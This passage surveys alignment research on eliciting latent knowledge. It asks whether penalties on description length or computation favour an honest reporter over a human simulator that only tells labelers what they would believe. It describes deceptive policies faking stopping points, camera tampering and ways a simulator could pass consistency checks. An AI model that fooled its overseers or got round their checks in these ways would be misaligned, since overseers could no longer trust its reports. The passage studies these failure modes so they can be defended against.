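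Hubinger's argument about search could still matter for question answering, depending on how varied the task is. A reporter for one predictor and one labeler performs a fixed translation, which training could build directly into the circuit. Learning inside the circuit is more plausible if each input contains sample answers from a new labeler and the circuit must answer the next question. If all the sample answers are correct, honest translation and simulation of that labeler both fit them, and the inner search might return whichever it reaches first. The chosen rule may account for only a tiny share of the gates, so showing that the honest reporter is smaller than the human simulator wouldn't settle which one the circuit runs.

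### Passing the penalty to inner searches

In a 2021 comment on *Open question*, Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his original question. But he thought a penalty on computation might still work if the search for small circuits is only an "innocent bystander" to an unsafe search inside the circuit, and if that inner search could be made to use the penalty too.

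He sketched how this might happen. Suppose developers find a "safe" way to search that performs as well as other methods and never produces deception, perhaps by heavily penalizing the computation in one part of a model. They use it to train a model M that makes long-range forecasts. Inside M, an unsafe search finds a second model, X, that does well on a small training set, and M outputs X's forecast. A person with AI assistance has to judge the forecast long before anyone can check it, and the best evidence for it is that X did well on the training set.

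M could instead have used the safe method to find another model, X*, that does equally well on that set. If X and X* disagree, a judge who understands the case for safe search will trust X* more. Training M on these judgements would therefore favour safe inner searches. Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether a speed penalty could be applied at every level in this way, but he found the idea plausible enough that people shouldn't avoid such penalties because of Hubinger's counterexample.

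The scheme works only if the judge can tell which kind of search M ran. That is a fact about M's internal workings, and getting M to report it honestly is an instance of the problem the penalty was meant to help solve.

Another suggestion from 2021 was that ordinary training might pass the penalty on to the inner search without extra help, because the search's computation counts towards the total. In the formula for that total, the search runs n candidates, each taking f computation, so the penalty favours candidates that are quick on average. But it puts almost no weight on f*, the computation needed to run the policy that the circuit finally uses.

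In 2022 James Lucassen, whom Hubinger mentored, tried to find a prior that "forwards", meaning that the search that scores best under it would ideally apply the same prior to its own candidates. Almost none of the attempts worked.

Lucassen began with a simple model of inner search called dovetailing. A dovetailer keeps a growing list of programs in order of length. In each round it adds some new programs and runs every program on the list for a few more steps, until one succeeds. There are exponentially many programs of a given length, so it roughly selects the program with the lowest value of

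a · (running time) + b · 2^(length),

where the ratio of a to b depends on how many programs and steps each round adds. The aim was to find a ratio for which the best dovetailer uses that same ratio. But the cost of writing down a ratio jumps about. A ratio of 50 to 100 reduces to 1 to 2 and takes about one bit, while 50 to 101 doesn't reduce and takes about twelve. A tiny change in the outer prior can therefore change which search wins, and the standard theorems for proving that a fixed point exists generally need changes to be smooth.

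Another attempt prohibited any gate from sending its output to more than one place, which makes the circuit a tree. Lucassen argued that if sub-tasks can't share gates, the tree must contain a separate part for each, and one oversized part would make the whole tree larger than necessary. A circuit that reads three bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1 shows a gap in this sketch. If the third bit indicates the sub-task, one sub-task is to test whether the first two bits differ and the other is to test whether they match. Each alone needs only one gate. The smallest tree for both has two gates and uses both every time, so it isn't minimal for either sub-task. The restriction also prevents a circuit from computing a value once and using it twice, and Lucassen suspected that it would prevent the circuit from generalizing at all.

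Lucassen also considered giving the model a tool that runs a candidate program on a training set and returns its average loss. Penalising the tool's computation less reduces the weight of f and l, so the final policy counts for more. With the earlier numbers, even if the tool's computation isn't penalised at all, generating candidates still uses 10,000 gates and the final policy only 100. The penalty would then favour policies that are quick to generate, which again looks like a preference for simple ones. A model might also hide unrelated computation inside the tool, where it is penalised less.

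Another design would have the model indicate whether it is answering directly or handing over to a new learning program, and would penalize only the last program in the chain. If the earlier programs receive the question, one of them can compute the answer and hand over a program that just prints it, so the penalty is almost zero. Without the question, the earlier programs can't tailor the next program to the problem.

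*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* tried to change the training tasks instead, using mazes as a toy model. Each maze has a short route with several turns, and fire escapes that lead to long, straight tunnels. The route might take 12 steps and a tunnel 30, but "walk straight ahead" is the simpler plan. An inner search that tries simple plans first will choose the tunnel, even if the outer penalty counts steps.

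The proposal was to start some training runs partway through a solved maze. The rest of the maze would be short enough to solve with quick rules and no inner search, and the model might later combine these rules to solve whole mazes. The post lists this as a failed approach. One difficulty is that the model could use the rules on the short problems and still search on the full mazes.

The same post also proposed measuring the final policy's running time directly. Developers would train a copy of the model to stop just before its inner search reaches the last candidate, then subtract the copy's running time from the original's. The penalty could then target the difference, which would be the time spent on the last candidate. But a deceptive policy that recognised the procedure could create a false stopping point, so that the subtraction measured only a harmless final piece of the computation.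 Finding the true stopping point requires extracting information about the model's own search, which is again a form of eliciting latent knowledge.

By 2024 Hubinger had concluded that preferring small circuits would not get rid of deceptive models. Even a penalty that applied to every inner search could favour the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote, calls a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword". The penalty may make training less likely to produce a model that searches for ways to meet a goal. But if such a model does arise, a substitute goal that takes less computation can win even if it performs worse. Suppose the intended goal gives a loss of 0.02 and takes 500 units of computation, while the substitute gives a loss of 0.05 and takes 50. If the penalty adds 0.0001 per unit, the intended goal's total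 is 0.07 and the substitute's is 0.055, so training selects the substitute, whereas without the penalty it would select the intended goal.

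## Which answerer takes fewer bits to describe

With perfect labels, a penalty on description length selects the honest reporter or the human simulator, whichever takes fewer bits to write down. In mid-2021 Christiano argued that this would be the human simulator, which in his argument reuses the predictor's model of the labeler. That December, Christiano and colleagues set out an intuitive case for the honest reporter, in which the simulator has to contain its own model of the labeler. They then looked for counterexamples to that case.

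### A pointer against a translation

Christiano's 2021 example is a system that watches several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People provide the labels by answering the same questions after the events. To make good forecasts, the system needs a world model that includes people and what they know. Suppose it forecasts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and that nobody else will notice. If asked, the honest reporter would reveal the blackmail, but the human simulator would not.

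The same world model forecasts how the labeler will answer a question. The human simulator therefore needs only a pointer, an instruction that picks out one part of the forecast, such as "whatever answer goes into the training set". The honest reporter needs rules that connect words like "train" and "blackmail" to states of the world model. Many of these rules are arbitrary facts about a language, so they can't be generated from a shorter rule.

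Christiano illustrated this with hypothetical numbers: a trillion bits (N) for the world model, 1,000 for the pointer and 10,000 for the translation. The human simulator then takes N + 1,000 bits and the honest reporter N + 10,000, so the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter. 10,000 bits is only about 1,250 characters of plain text, far less than a dictionary, but the simulator is shorter as long as the translation is longer than the pointer.

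Although a gap of 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, it means a simplicity prior favours the simulator by a factor of 2^9,000, a number with about 2,700 digits. Collecting more correct labels doesn't change that factor, because both reporters fit all of them.

### Reading language off a model of people

The honest reporter might also reuse parts of the world model. Hubinger examines this possibility in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano. He considers a network that has a world model W and deduces statements from it. The honest reporter translates the question into such a statement and the result back into words. The human simulator searches the deductions for one of the form "the human answers a to question q" and outputs a. It can treat q as a string of characters without using its meaning.

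Let K(A | B) be the number of bits needed to describe A when B is already available. With H for the honest reporter and S for the human simulator, the honest reporter is at least as short if

K(H | W) ≤ K(S | W).

Without W, the honest reporter is much longer, because it has to contain the meaning of a whole language. Hubinger thinks the gap in length could plausibly close if the reporter can use W. A world model that includes people should contain a lot of information about how they use language, and the honest reporter could reuse it.

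He describes two cases in which this fails. In one, the world model represents people as collections of neurons. It can forecast what they will say but doesn't list what their words mean, so the honest reporter still has to supply that dictionary. In the other, the world model represents human reasoning at a higher level, as a procedure that turns evidence into sentences. The honest reporter can get a dictionary from that procedure, but the procedure includes people's mistakes, because forecasting what people say requires them.

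For example, the procedure might contain the rule "if the picture shows the diamond on the pedestal, say that the diamond is there". Used as a dictionary entry, this rule translates "the diamond is there" as "the picture shows the diamond". A reporter that uses the entry answers "yes" when the thief puts up a perfect fake screen, just as the human simulator does. An honest reporter needs extra bits to distinguish what the sentence means from the evidence that leads people to say it. The shortest translator that borrows from a human model may therefore give the labeler's answers.

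### Writing out a whole person

The intuitive case that the honest reporter takes fewer bits to describe starts with a simulator that can't reuse the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a simulator must contain everything the labeler believes about how the world works, and a method for drawing conclusions from those beliefs. The honest reporter only has to locate each of the labeler's concepts in the predictor's state. It doesn't have to specify how the concepts relate to one another, because the predictor has already computed what happens.

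Both reporters need the function Answer, so the difference in their description lengths depends on the honest reporter's translation T and the simulator's P and O. P and O represent the labeler's beliefs about the world and about what the camera would show.

Asking fewer kinds of question should favor the honest reporter over the simulator. If a reporter only has to say where diamonds are, an honest one needs to locate just a few concepts. A simulator may still need most of the labeler's beliefs, since a person judging whether a diamond is real may draw on knowledge of cameras, thieves and glass. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even one reliable narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

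Their counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very different from human ones. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the honest reporter has to identify which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the reporter must also identify which collections of molecules form a body. Atoms add another layer of translation, and physical fields add one more. The labeler's beliefs stay the same throughout, so the simulator's length does too. The numbers in this table are invented to show the crossover.

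| What the predictor represents | Honest reporter (bits) | Simulator with its own human model (bits) | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 10,000 | 50,000 | Honest |
| Molecules | 25,000 | 50,000 | Honest |
| Atoms | 45,000 | 50,000 | Honest |
| Fields | 70,000 | 50,000 | Simulator |

Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't very realistic, and that it can't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they see no obvious upper limit on the length of a translation, and they think it may already be long for existing neural networks, whose inner workings look complicated.

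In the Game of Life, the object D is a pattern of five live cells that fits in a 3-by-3 square, so nine bits are enough to describe it. If D were instead an irregular pattern filling a 1,000-by-1,000 square, the honest reporter might need a million bits to describe it, while people's rule that D moves diagonally would stay the same length. Christiano and colleagues assume that descriptions of cell patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells and that people's rules grow more slowly. Under that assumption, the human simulator is shorter for large enough objects, even though it contains a complete model of a human.

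### What decides the comparison

The numbers in the table apply only if the predictor contains no human model that the simulator can use. If it contains one, and a pointer to the labeler's answers takes 1,000 bits, the simulator is shorter in every row. The honest reporter can then match it only by using the human model too, which requires a model whose meanings can be read without the human's mistakes. The pointer's length also depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents only fields, even finding the answer the labeler typed may take a long description.

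A predictor trained to forecast conversations certainly has a human model that a reporter could reuse, but one trained on video of an empty vault may have none worth reusing. Christiano and colleagues consider reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together, and they say Christiano had reuse in mind in his earlier argument. But they focus on simulators with their own human model. Preventing a reporter from reusing the predictor's model doesn't prevent it from modelling people by itself, and that may still take fewer bits than translating. The problem can then arise with any predictor, whether or not it models people.

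The honest reporter is therefore most likely to take fewer bits to describe when the predictor has concepts close to human ones but no usable model of the labeler. These conditions are hard to meet together in practice, because a predictor that has learned from a lot of human language and behaviour is likely to have both familiar concepts and a detailed model of people.

In Christiano's accounting, the simulator's 1,000 bits only specify where to find the model of the questioner, which it borrows from the N-bit world model. The honest network has the same world model, so it also contains the model of the questioner. Finding that model in the network as a whole would therefore not show which reporter the network uses.

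A compiled imitation might be shorter than both the honest reporter and the simulator. If all the training questions concern diamonds on pedestals, the hard-wired rule about sparkling could take a few hundred bits. A compiled imitation grows as the questions become more varied, because each new kind of question needs new shortcuts. Varied questions therefore put compiled imitation at a disadvantage, but they don't favor the honest reporter over the simulator.

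### Making knowledge of language pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way to remove the advantage the simulator has when it can borrow. He observed that the honest network describes language twice, once in its translation rules and again in its model of the people who speak it. If the translation rules came first, they could shorten the description of the people.

The proposal gives the network a single world model and two output parts, called heads. One head is an honest reporter and the other is a human simulator. Imagine choosing the network's parameters in two stages:

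1. Choose both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions.
2. Choose the rest of the world model at random, and repeat until the two heads agree on every training question.

The repetition in the second stage saves bits. Suppose 20 bits remain to be chosen, which allows about a million completions, and one completion in 1,024 makes the heads agree. Then about 1,000 completions pass, and picking out one of them takes 10 bits instead of 20, so the agreement condition saves 10 bits. In general, if a fraction f of completions pass, the condition saves −log₂ f bits.

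Once the honest head is fixed, most randomly chosen people would make the heads disagree because they would use words wrongly. Christiano supposes that a random person would use language correctly with probability 2^(−10,000), the same as a random set of translation rules. Requiring the heads to agree then saves 10,000 bits.

| Network | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator only | – | – | N + 1,000 |
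| Honest reporter only | – | – | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, agreement not required | N/2 + 11,000 | N/2 | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, agreement required | N/2 + 11,000 | N/2 − 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The last total equals the total for the simulator alone. The condition saves no bits in describing a network with two copies of the simulator, because the copies agree no matter what the people in the world model are like.

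A simplicity prior could in principle find such a compressed description by itself. But the resulting network would have to solve the second-stage search every time it answered a question, making it very slow. Christiano's proposal does that search during training instead.

### Why this only levels the odds

The condition can't save more bits than it takes to describe the honest head. A completion can always make the two heads agree by building a copy of the honest head into the world model and having the simulated people answer from it. This takes about 10,000 bits, so at least about one in 2^10,000 completions meets the condition, which limits the saving to about 10,000 bits. Christiano therefore expected the saving, at best, to offset the bits used to describe the honest head, with no bias in its favour.

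The saving can also be smaller if random world models tend to produce competent speakers, because agreement is then less surprising. They might do so if they simulated the evolution of language from the start of the universe. If one random person in 2^4,000 used language correctly, the condition would save only 4,000 bits and the total would be N + 7,000, or 6,000 more than the simulator alone.

Even a perfect tie rules out neither head, and they agree on all the training questions. To favour the honest one, Christiano added a second, more careful labeling process that uses more evidence and help from AI systems. The agreement condition still uses a small set of questions that the ordinary labeler answers correctly. The network's answering head must also fit a larger set, which includes cases where the careful process found a mistake by the ordinary labeler.

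A simulator of the ordinary labeler no longer works as the answering head, because it gets those cases wrong. A simulator of the careful process gets them right, but Christiano supposes that it takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. Pairing an honest answering head with a simulator of the ordinary labeler takes 11,000 bits and saves 10,000, for a total of N + 1,000. The best pairs that answer by simulating the careful process total N + 2,000, so the honest pair takes 1,000 fewer bits.

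This margin comes entirely from the extra length of the careful process. It disappears if that process takes only a few more bits to describe than the ordinary labeler. It also disappears if simulators of the two processes rarely agree in random worlds, because requiring them to agree would then save many bits too. Christiano called his own assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

The proposal also doesn't clearly help against a simulator that contains its own human model. That simulator's description can be shortened in a similar way, because the labeler's beliefs and the predictor describe the same world, so one can shorten the description of the other. The honest network must then specify the translation T, while the simulator must specify only the labeler's beliefs that the predictor doesn't already imply. Christiano thought the simulator could very plausibly be shorter. People form their beliefs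 partly by looking for simple theories that predict well, so a simplicity prior suits those beliefs, and nothing comparable makes T short.

### Conditioning on the dataset

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* tests the two-headed proposal by looking for dishonest networks that score better under the same rules. Hubinger starts by noting that the first stage can impose any condition on the second, not just agreement between an honest head and a simulator. One head can output answers while the other outputs whether some chosen condition holds. The condition adds only the bits needed to state it to the network's description length, and any bits it saves are subtracted.

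One such condition is that the world model predicts well. Suppose each training input splits into two parts, the first of which predicts the second, as the start of a video may predict its end. The dishonest network's first stage then contains only a human simulator and a test of whether the world model predicts the second part of every training input from the first. The whole world model moves to the second stage. Very few random world models pass this test, so the test saves an enormous number of bits.

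Suppose the test takes 500 bits to state and saves 90% of N. The dishonest network then takes 1,000 bits for the simulator, 500 for the test and 0.1N for what remains of the world model, or 0.1N + 1,500 in total. The original honest pair takes N + 1,000. If N is a trillion, the dishonest network is about 900 billion bits shorter.

The obvious defence is to give the honest pair the same test, which also reduces its world model to 0.1N bits. But the pair still has to recover the 10,000 bits of its honest head from the agreement condition, and that condition now saves much less. A world model that predicts everything in the training inputs, including what people say in them, probably already contains people who use language correctly. If agreement saves only 1,000 further bits, the honest pair comes to

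0.1N + 1,000 + 10,000 + 500 − 1,000 = 0.1N + 10,500,

which is 9,000 more than the dishonest network. The prediction test has forced knowledge of language into the second stage, but the honest head has to be complete in the first stage and can't use it.

Hubinger considered this attack probably the most damaging to the original proposal. His fix requires the condition to hold for every possible input, not just the training inputs. No world model can predict the second part of arbitrary inputs, most of which are nonsense, so the dishonest network would need a further test to pick out realistic inputs. Telling which inputs could really occur comes close to predicting the world, so that test might take nearly as many bits as the world model.

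### A human model that understands nothing

This repair creates another problem, because an honest reporter and a human simulator should not agree on every input. They are supposed to differ when a fake screen fools the labeler. The condition therefore has to require the heads to agree except on questions the labeler couldn't be expected to understand and answer correctly. To apply this exception, the network has to use its model of the labeler, which the second stage supplies.

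A random second stage might supply a person who understands nothing. The exception then covers every question, so the condition holds even if the heads agree on nothing. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem.

Suppose such a person takes 20 bits to describe. About one random completion in a million then contains this person, and all of these completions pass. The fraction that pass is therefore at least about 2^(−20), and the condition saves at most about 20 bits instead of 10,000. If u is the number of bits needed to state the exception, the honest pair's total is at least

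N + 11,000 + u − 20 = N + 10,980 + u,

compared with N + 1,000 for the human simulator alone.

Training would never select a network with this ignorant person in it, because the network's predictions of human behaviour would be wrong. But the saving depends on how rarely completions pass, including completions that the data later rule out. The ignorant person makes passing common, so passing gives almost no saving to the network that contains a realistic labeler.

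Hubinger thought this problem was essentially fatal to the repaired proposal unless the exception can be defined without the human model. Developers could require agreement only on questions about basic facts, if "basic" has a short definition that doesn't refer to people. He didn't think such a definition would be very hard to find, but he didn't give one. Without it, developers must choose between a condition on the training inputs, which fails because of the prediction test, and one on all inputs, which fails because of the ignorant person.

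His other attacks exploit the bits needed to specify which parameters belong to which stage and to state what a labeler should understand. They also exploit conditions that require only logical consistency or the prediction of digitally signed documents, and human models altered to avoid situations where their behaviour would be complicated.

Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He did not think his modified algorithm had succeeded, but he was reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with the human simulator's advantage.

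### Using the translation to shorten the predictor

Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to reporters that don't borrow. Given the labeler's beliefs, a description of how they correspond to the predictor's state also gives a lot of information about the predictor, so the bits that describe the translation could also help describe the predictor. To reward this, they propose penalizing a reporter that works with many different predictors. If someone rearranges the predictor's internal state, an honest reporter gives gibberish, but a human simulator still works as long as it can find the predicted video.

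This can't recover more bits than the predictor contains. Suppose the predictor consists of a few physical laws that take 2,000 bits and apply to an enormous number of atoms, and an honest translation takes 10,000 bits. Even if the translation determined the laws completely, 8,000 bits would remain unrecovered. A dishonest reporter could also memorise the 2,000 bits and answer nonsensically whenever the predictor differs from them. It would then work with only one predictor, so it would avoid the penalty with few extra bits.

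A realistic predictor also has to specify what the world contains at the start, including people, and that takes many more bits than the laws. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this fixes the method. A human simulator describes how people answer questions as fully as an honest reporter does, so both shorten the part of the predictor that concerns people by the same amount. The honest reporter can gain an advantage only by shortening the rest of the predictor.

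Another of their suggestions shortens the translation itself. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, a reporter could list a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle. Training would then search for a configuration of quarks that fits these facts. The list could be much shorter than either a full description of the configuration or everything a person believes about diamonds. But the search needs a restriction that rules out human simulators, since "whatever people would call a diamond" fits the same facts. Christiano and colleagues propose learning that restriction during training, but say it isn't clear that a suitable one exists.

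## Which answerer takes less computation

A human model that takes few bits to describe can still take a long time to run, so penalizing computation may select a different reporter than penalizing description length. This comparison again assumes perfect labels. In 2021 Christiano proposed penalizing computation to find a reporter that doesn't simulate people.

### A small circuit on a frozen predictor

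Developers train a predictor and freeze its parameters. They then train a reporter that receives only a question and the predictor's activations, the numbers that the predictor computes on a given input. They choose the smallest circuit among the reporters that answer the training questions well.

Christiano considered two kinds of predictor. One runs a low-level model of physics, so the reporter has to recognise a cat from physical states instead of from pixels. The other deduces statements in an internal language, so the reporter has to put the intermediate deductions into ordinary words.

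He expected the smallest reporter would never run a model of a human, because hard-coding the facts about how people answer questions would be faster. He also had a reason to think a small circuit could read the predictor's state. A predictor that makes deductions from sentences in its own language must read those sentences, so there is some fast way to read them. But the parts of a predictor develop together and can adapt to one another, whereas the reporter has to read a state that is already fixed. The predictor may also reuse the same parameters many times and be slow to use its own representations, in which case reading them its way might take a large circuit.

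Even if Christiano was right that the smallest reporter contains no model of a human, it could still be a compiled imitation. Hard-coded facts about answers can link words either to the physical states the predictor has computed, which is honest reporting, or to features of the picture it predicts, which is imitation.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a working note that preceded the Alignment Research Center's report, describes a world in which this choice matters. People see the grid as a 1,000 by 1,000 array of live-cell counts, each covering 10^7 by 10^7 cells. They distinguish still life, whose cells stay the same, from "soup", whose cells keep changing pseudo-randomly. But someone could build soup that regulates its own counts to look like still life.

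Suppose the training questions ask whether the region covered by one count is soup, and no training case contains self-regulating soup. A compiled imitation can compare the region's counts in two successive frames and answer "soup" if they differ. A count of up to 10^14 takes 47 bits, so this needs 93 gates: 47 to compare the bits and 46 to combine the results. An honest reporter can compare the region's cells in the two frames. If 1% of the cells in soup differ between the frames, it needs to compare about 1,000 cells, using 1,999 gates, to miss soup less than once in 20,000 cases.

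Neither circuit models a person, and both answer the training questions almost perfectly. The smaller one gives the wrong answer about self-regulating soup. The result would be different if the predictor's state contained a single bit recording whether the region was soup, because the honest reporter could then output that bit without using any gates.

Christiano called the proposal "kind of silly" but worth exploring. His main doubt was that it prevents the reporter from sharing parameters with the predictor's model of people. Sharing makes networks more efficient, so he thought a method that has to prevent it would be unstable. He also saw a problem if the predictor has already computed the labeler's answer, because the smallest reporter could copy it.

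### Looking up an answer or working it out

Christiano and colleagues examined penalties on computation time in a simplified model where the labeler and the predictor both do inference in Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire, with arrows showing which variables directly influence which others. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the rest.

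The human simulator fixes the video and the actions in the labeler's net, and has to do inference in the whole net to answer even one question. The honest reporter can use the inference the predictor has already done, so it might only have to look up the few variables that matter for the question.

This advantage is clearest when the penalty applies to each question separately. Once a simulator has worked out everything the labeler would believe about a video, it can use those beliefs to answer a thousand questions about the video. If developers measured the total time for all thousand, the inference would add little time per question.

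The computation the honest reporter needs can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 variables, where answering almost any question may require processing many of them. Suppose a question depends on one variable in a thousand, and each takes ten steps to process. The honest reporter then takes 10^11 steps. If inference in the labeler's net takes 10^9 steps, the simulator is a hundred times faster. The simulator's computation also stays the same when the predictor grows.

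Christiano has argued that the honest reporter can only become so complex relative to the predictor, because at worst it could repeat the predictor's whole computation and add a fixed amount of work to express the result in human terms. This limit rises as the predictor grows, so the simulator could still become faster than the honest reporter. The limit also applies only if the predictor's state contains the answer. A predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without representing whether the diamond is inside. Working that out from the positions is easy, but other questions could require much more work.

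### When the simulator has to work harder

The counterexample assumes the simulator's inference takes a fixed amount of work. That assumption may be false if the labels come from someone who knows more than a person watching the video. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses weakness 9 to tamper with the camera. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning gives the wrong answer.

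A stronger human simulator could still match the operator's labels. It would use people's beliefs about the world but draw better conclusions from them, for example by checking all hundred weaknesses. Drawing those conclusions takes more computation as the number of possibilities grows. The predictor already had to identify weakness 9 to forecast the video correctly, so the honest reporter can reuse that result. If the training questions become harder as the predictor grows, the honest reporter might stay faster.

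Christiano explained that the honest reporter can save at most about as many bits as the human model contains, no matter how large the predictor is. But it can save as much computation time as a simulator spends on inference, which can increase as computers get larger.

A reader objected that help from AI systems would also give the labeler a larger model of the world, so the simulator would need more bits. Christiano agreed and said that bits and computation did not differ in kind. But he thought developers were more likely to be able to keep producing harder computations than to keep adding complexity to what a person can understand. He also thought that a small number of high-quality labels would be enough to rule out bad reporters, which would let developers use far more computation on each label than the predictor uses on one input.

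### Whether training contains the right hard questions

Hard inference problems put the simulator at a disadvantage only if it has to solve them to do well in training. Suppose the operator writes a message and encrypts it on camera. Working out the original text from the video could take an impossible amount of computation. But the predictor can't decrypt the message either, so the honest reporter has no answer to look up. Both reporters fail, so the simulator does no worse in training if it stops early.

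A question can separate the reporters only if the labeler knows the answer and the predictor computes it to forecast the video. Inferring the answer from the video must also take much more computation than reading it from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues add that honest translation has to be the best way to save time, because training might otherwise find a faster simulator. They didn't construct a training set that meets these conditions, but they thought this approach was much more promising than the ones they had considered earlier.

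Some entrants in the 2022 prize contest tried to make simulation harder by hiding random parts of the simulator's input. The simulator would then have to infer whether the labeler had seen a decisive clue. The Alignment Research Center replied that a modified simulator could give the best answer under this uncertainty, while assuming that the labeler had been confident enough to answer. If the original simulator is much faster than the honest reporter, the modified one can still be faster than the reporter.

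The Center accepted that simulating a labeler who has extensive AI help might be too slow, or might even give the right answer to every question. Showing that it is too slow would require a new argument for why the simulation takes so much work, and a way to make that work necessary for predicting the training labels.

### Larger objects in the Game of Life

In their Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues assume that the honest reporter has to match every cell in an object's pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. They also assume that people see coarser counts when objects are larger. The simulator starts from those counts, so its work grows more slowly than the number of cells, and it is faster than the honest reporter for large enough objects.

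The table uses invented numbers for the steps each reporter takes on one history. For a pattern of n cells, the honest reporter takes n steps. The first simulator always takes 10^7 steps, and the second takes 10^4 · √n. The third takes 10n because its training questions get harder as the predictor has to track more cells.

| Cells in the pattern | Honest reporter | Simulator with fixed work | Simulator with slowly growing work | Simulator with increasingly hard questions |
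|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^4 | 10^7 | 10^6 | 10^5 |
| 10^6 | 10^6 | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^7 |
| 10^8 | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^8 | 10^9 |
| 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^11 |

With a million cells, the honest reporter is ten times faster than any of the simulators. With 10^10 cells, it is 1,000 times slower than the first simulator and ten times slower than the second, but still ten times faster than the third. If a simulator's work grows more slowly with n than the honest reporter's, the simulator is faster once n is large enough. If both grow in proportion to n, as in the last column, which one is faster depends on the number of steps per cell.

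The honest reporter might not have to match every cell, however. If 200 cells are enough to recognise the object in every training history, it could check only those, regardless of the pattern's size. That would make it faster than all three simulators in every row. But it would also report the object when only those 200 cells matched. A penalty on computation favours shortcuts in the honest reporter too, and these can fail outside training.

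Another proposal in the prize contest relied on the honest reporter being simplest or fastest for small predictors. Developers would train a series of gradually more powerful predictors, with a reporter for each, and penalise large changes from one reporter to the next. If the first reporter was honest, small updates might keep later ones honest, while switching to a human simulator would be a larger change.

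The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a predictor that develops a second way of making forecasts. For instance, it might start by tracking cells and later also track gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. The predictor could phase in the new method by giving it little weight at first, but the honest reporter would immediately need a complete translation for it. If adding a human simulator were a smaller change than adding that translation, training could produce a reporter that translates honestly from the old method and simulates the labeler for the new one.

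### Comparing answers across many inputs

A human simulator can handle each input separately. Christiano and colleagues suggest making this harder by checking whether its answers are consistent across inputs. For example, a person could compare two cases with nearly identical actions and video, where tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering in that case but not the other, it may be reporting only what people can detect.

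They also describe a check that uses probabilities. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault's AI system stops the theft, which it does 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, the system tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some of its action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. People can see this but don't know that it helps to corrupt the camera. When the system takes one of these sequences, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49%, while people still give it 1%. In those cases the diamond appears safe about 50% of the time, although people would expect 2%.

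The human simulator explains the predicted videos as a person would. When the diamond appears safe, it gives about equal probability to tampering and to a successful defence. Across all the cases with the unusual memory access, it therefore reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It almost never reports both, although they would occur together about 6% of the time if independent. The honest reporter gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, with both occurring about 0.5% of the time, as independence would predict. Developers could penalise the simulator's negative correlation between tampering and a safe diamond.

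To avoid such penalties, the simulator has to consider how its answer fits with its answers on other inputs. If developers choose the inputs for each check at random, it might need to consider exponentially many combinations. The honest reporter doesn't need to plan for these checks, so it could be faster.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers who try to convince a verifier with limited computing power. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, whether or not it is true. Two provers who can't communicate have to keep their stories consistent without knowing what the verifier has asked the other, so telling the truth is their best strategy for a much broader class of problems than with one prover.

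### How a simulator could pass the checks

The simulator could try to remove the correlations that the check would penalise. It would start with what the labeler would believe, look for groups of facts where human inference produces such a correlation, and adjust its answers in the opposite direction without changing the predicted video. It would repeat this until the penalty was small enough.

Most of this work depends on the size of the labeler's model, which might be tiny compared with the predictor. But the simulator also has to account for errors in the labeler's expectations. In the vault example, the diamond appears safe more often than people expect. The obvious way to detect such errors is to run the predictor on several inputs, which could take a lot of computation.

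Christiano and colleagues suggest that the simulator could use an intermediate model instead. If the labeler's model has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10^12 N. The intermediate model would be accurate enough to find many of the labeler's errors. If computation is proportional to size, running the intermediate model 1,000 times takes 2,000N steps. An honest reporter that had to process one millionth of the predictor would take 10^6 N steps, or 500 times as many.

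Christiano and colleagues suspected that there would always be some way to pass the checks dishonestly, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, several consistent explanations can fit the same observations, and people also rely on assumptions such as that simple theories which worked before will continue to work. But Christiano and colleagues considered their case against these checks "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still give the honest reporter a large advantage in computation.

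Christiano had also sketched a way to penalise the computation needed to show that a reporter is consistent. Developers would start with relationships that people know, such as the fact that dogs bark at cats. The reporter would need a rule for finding each concept in the predictor's state, and a small simulation showing that the concepts behave as people expect. The penalty would count the computation used by the rule and the simulation.

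The honest reporter might only need to simulate the animals. A human simulator, which identifies a dog by making the inference a human would make from the camera picture, would also have to simulate the camera and do the inference. If simulating the animals takes 1 million steps and simulating the camera and doing the inference takes another 10 million, the honest reporter needs 1 million steps and the human simulator needs 11 million.

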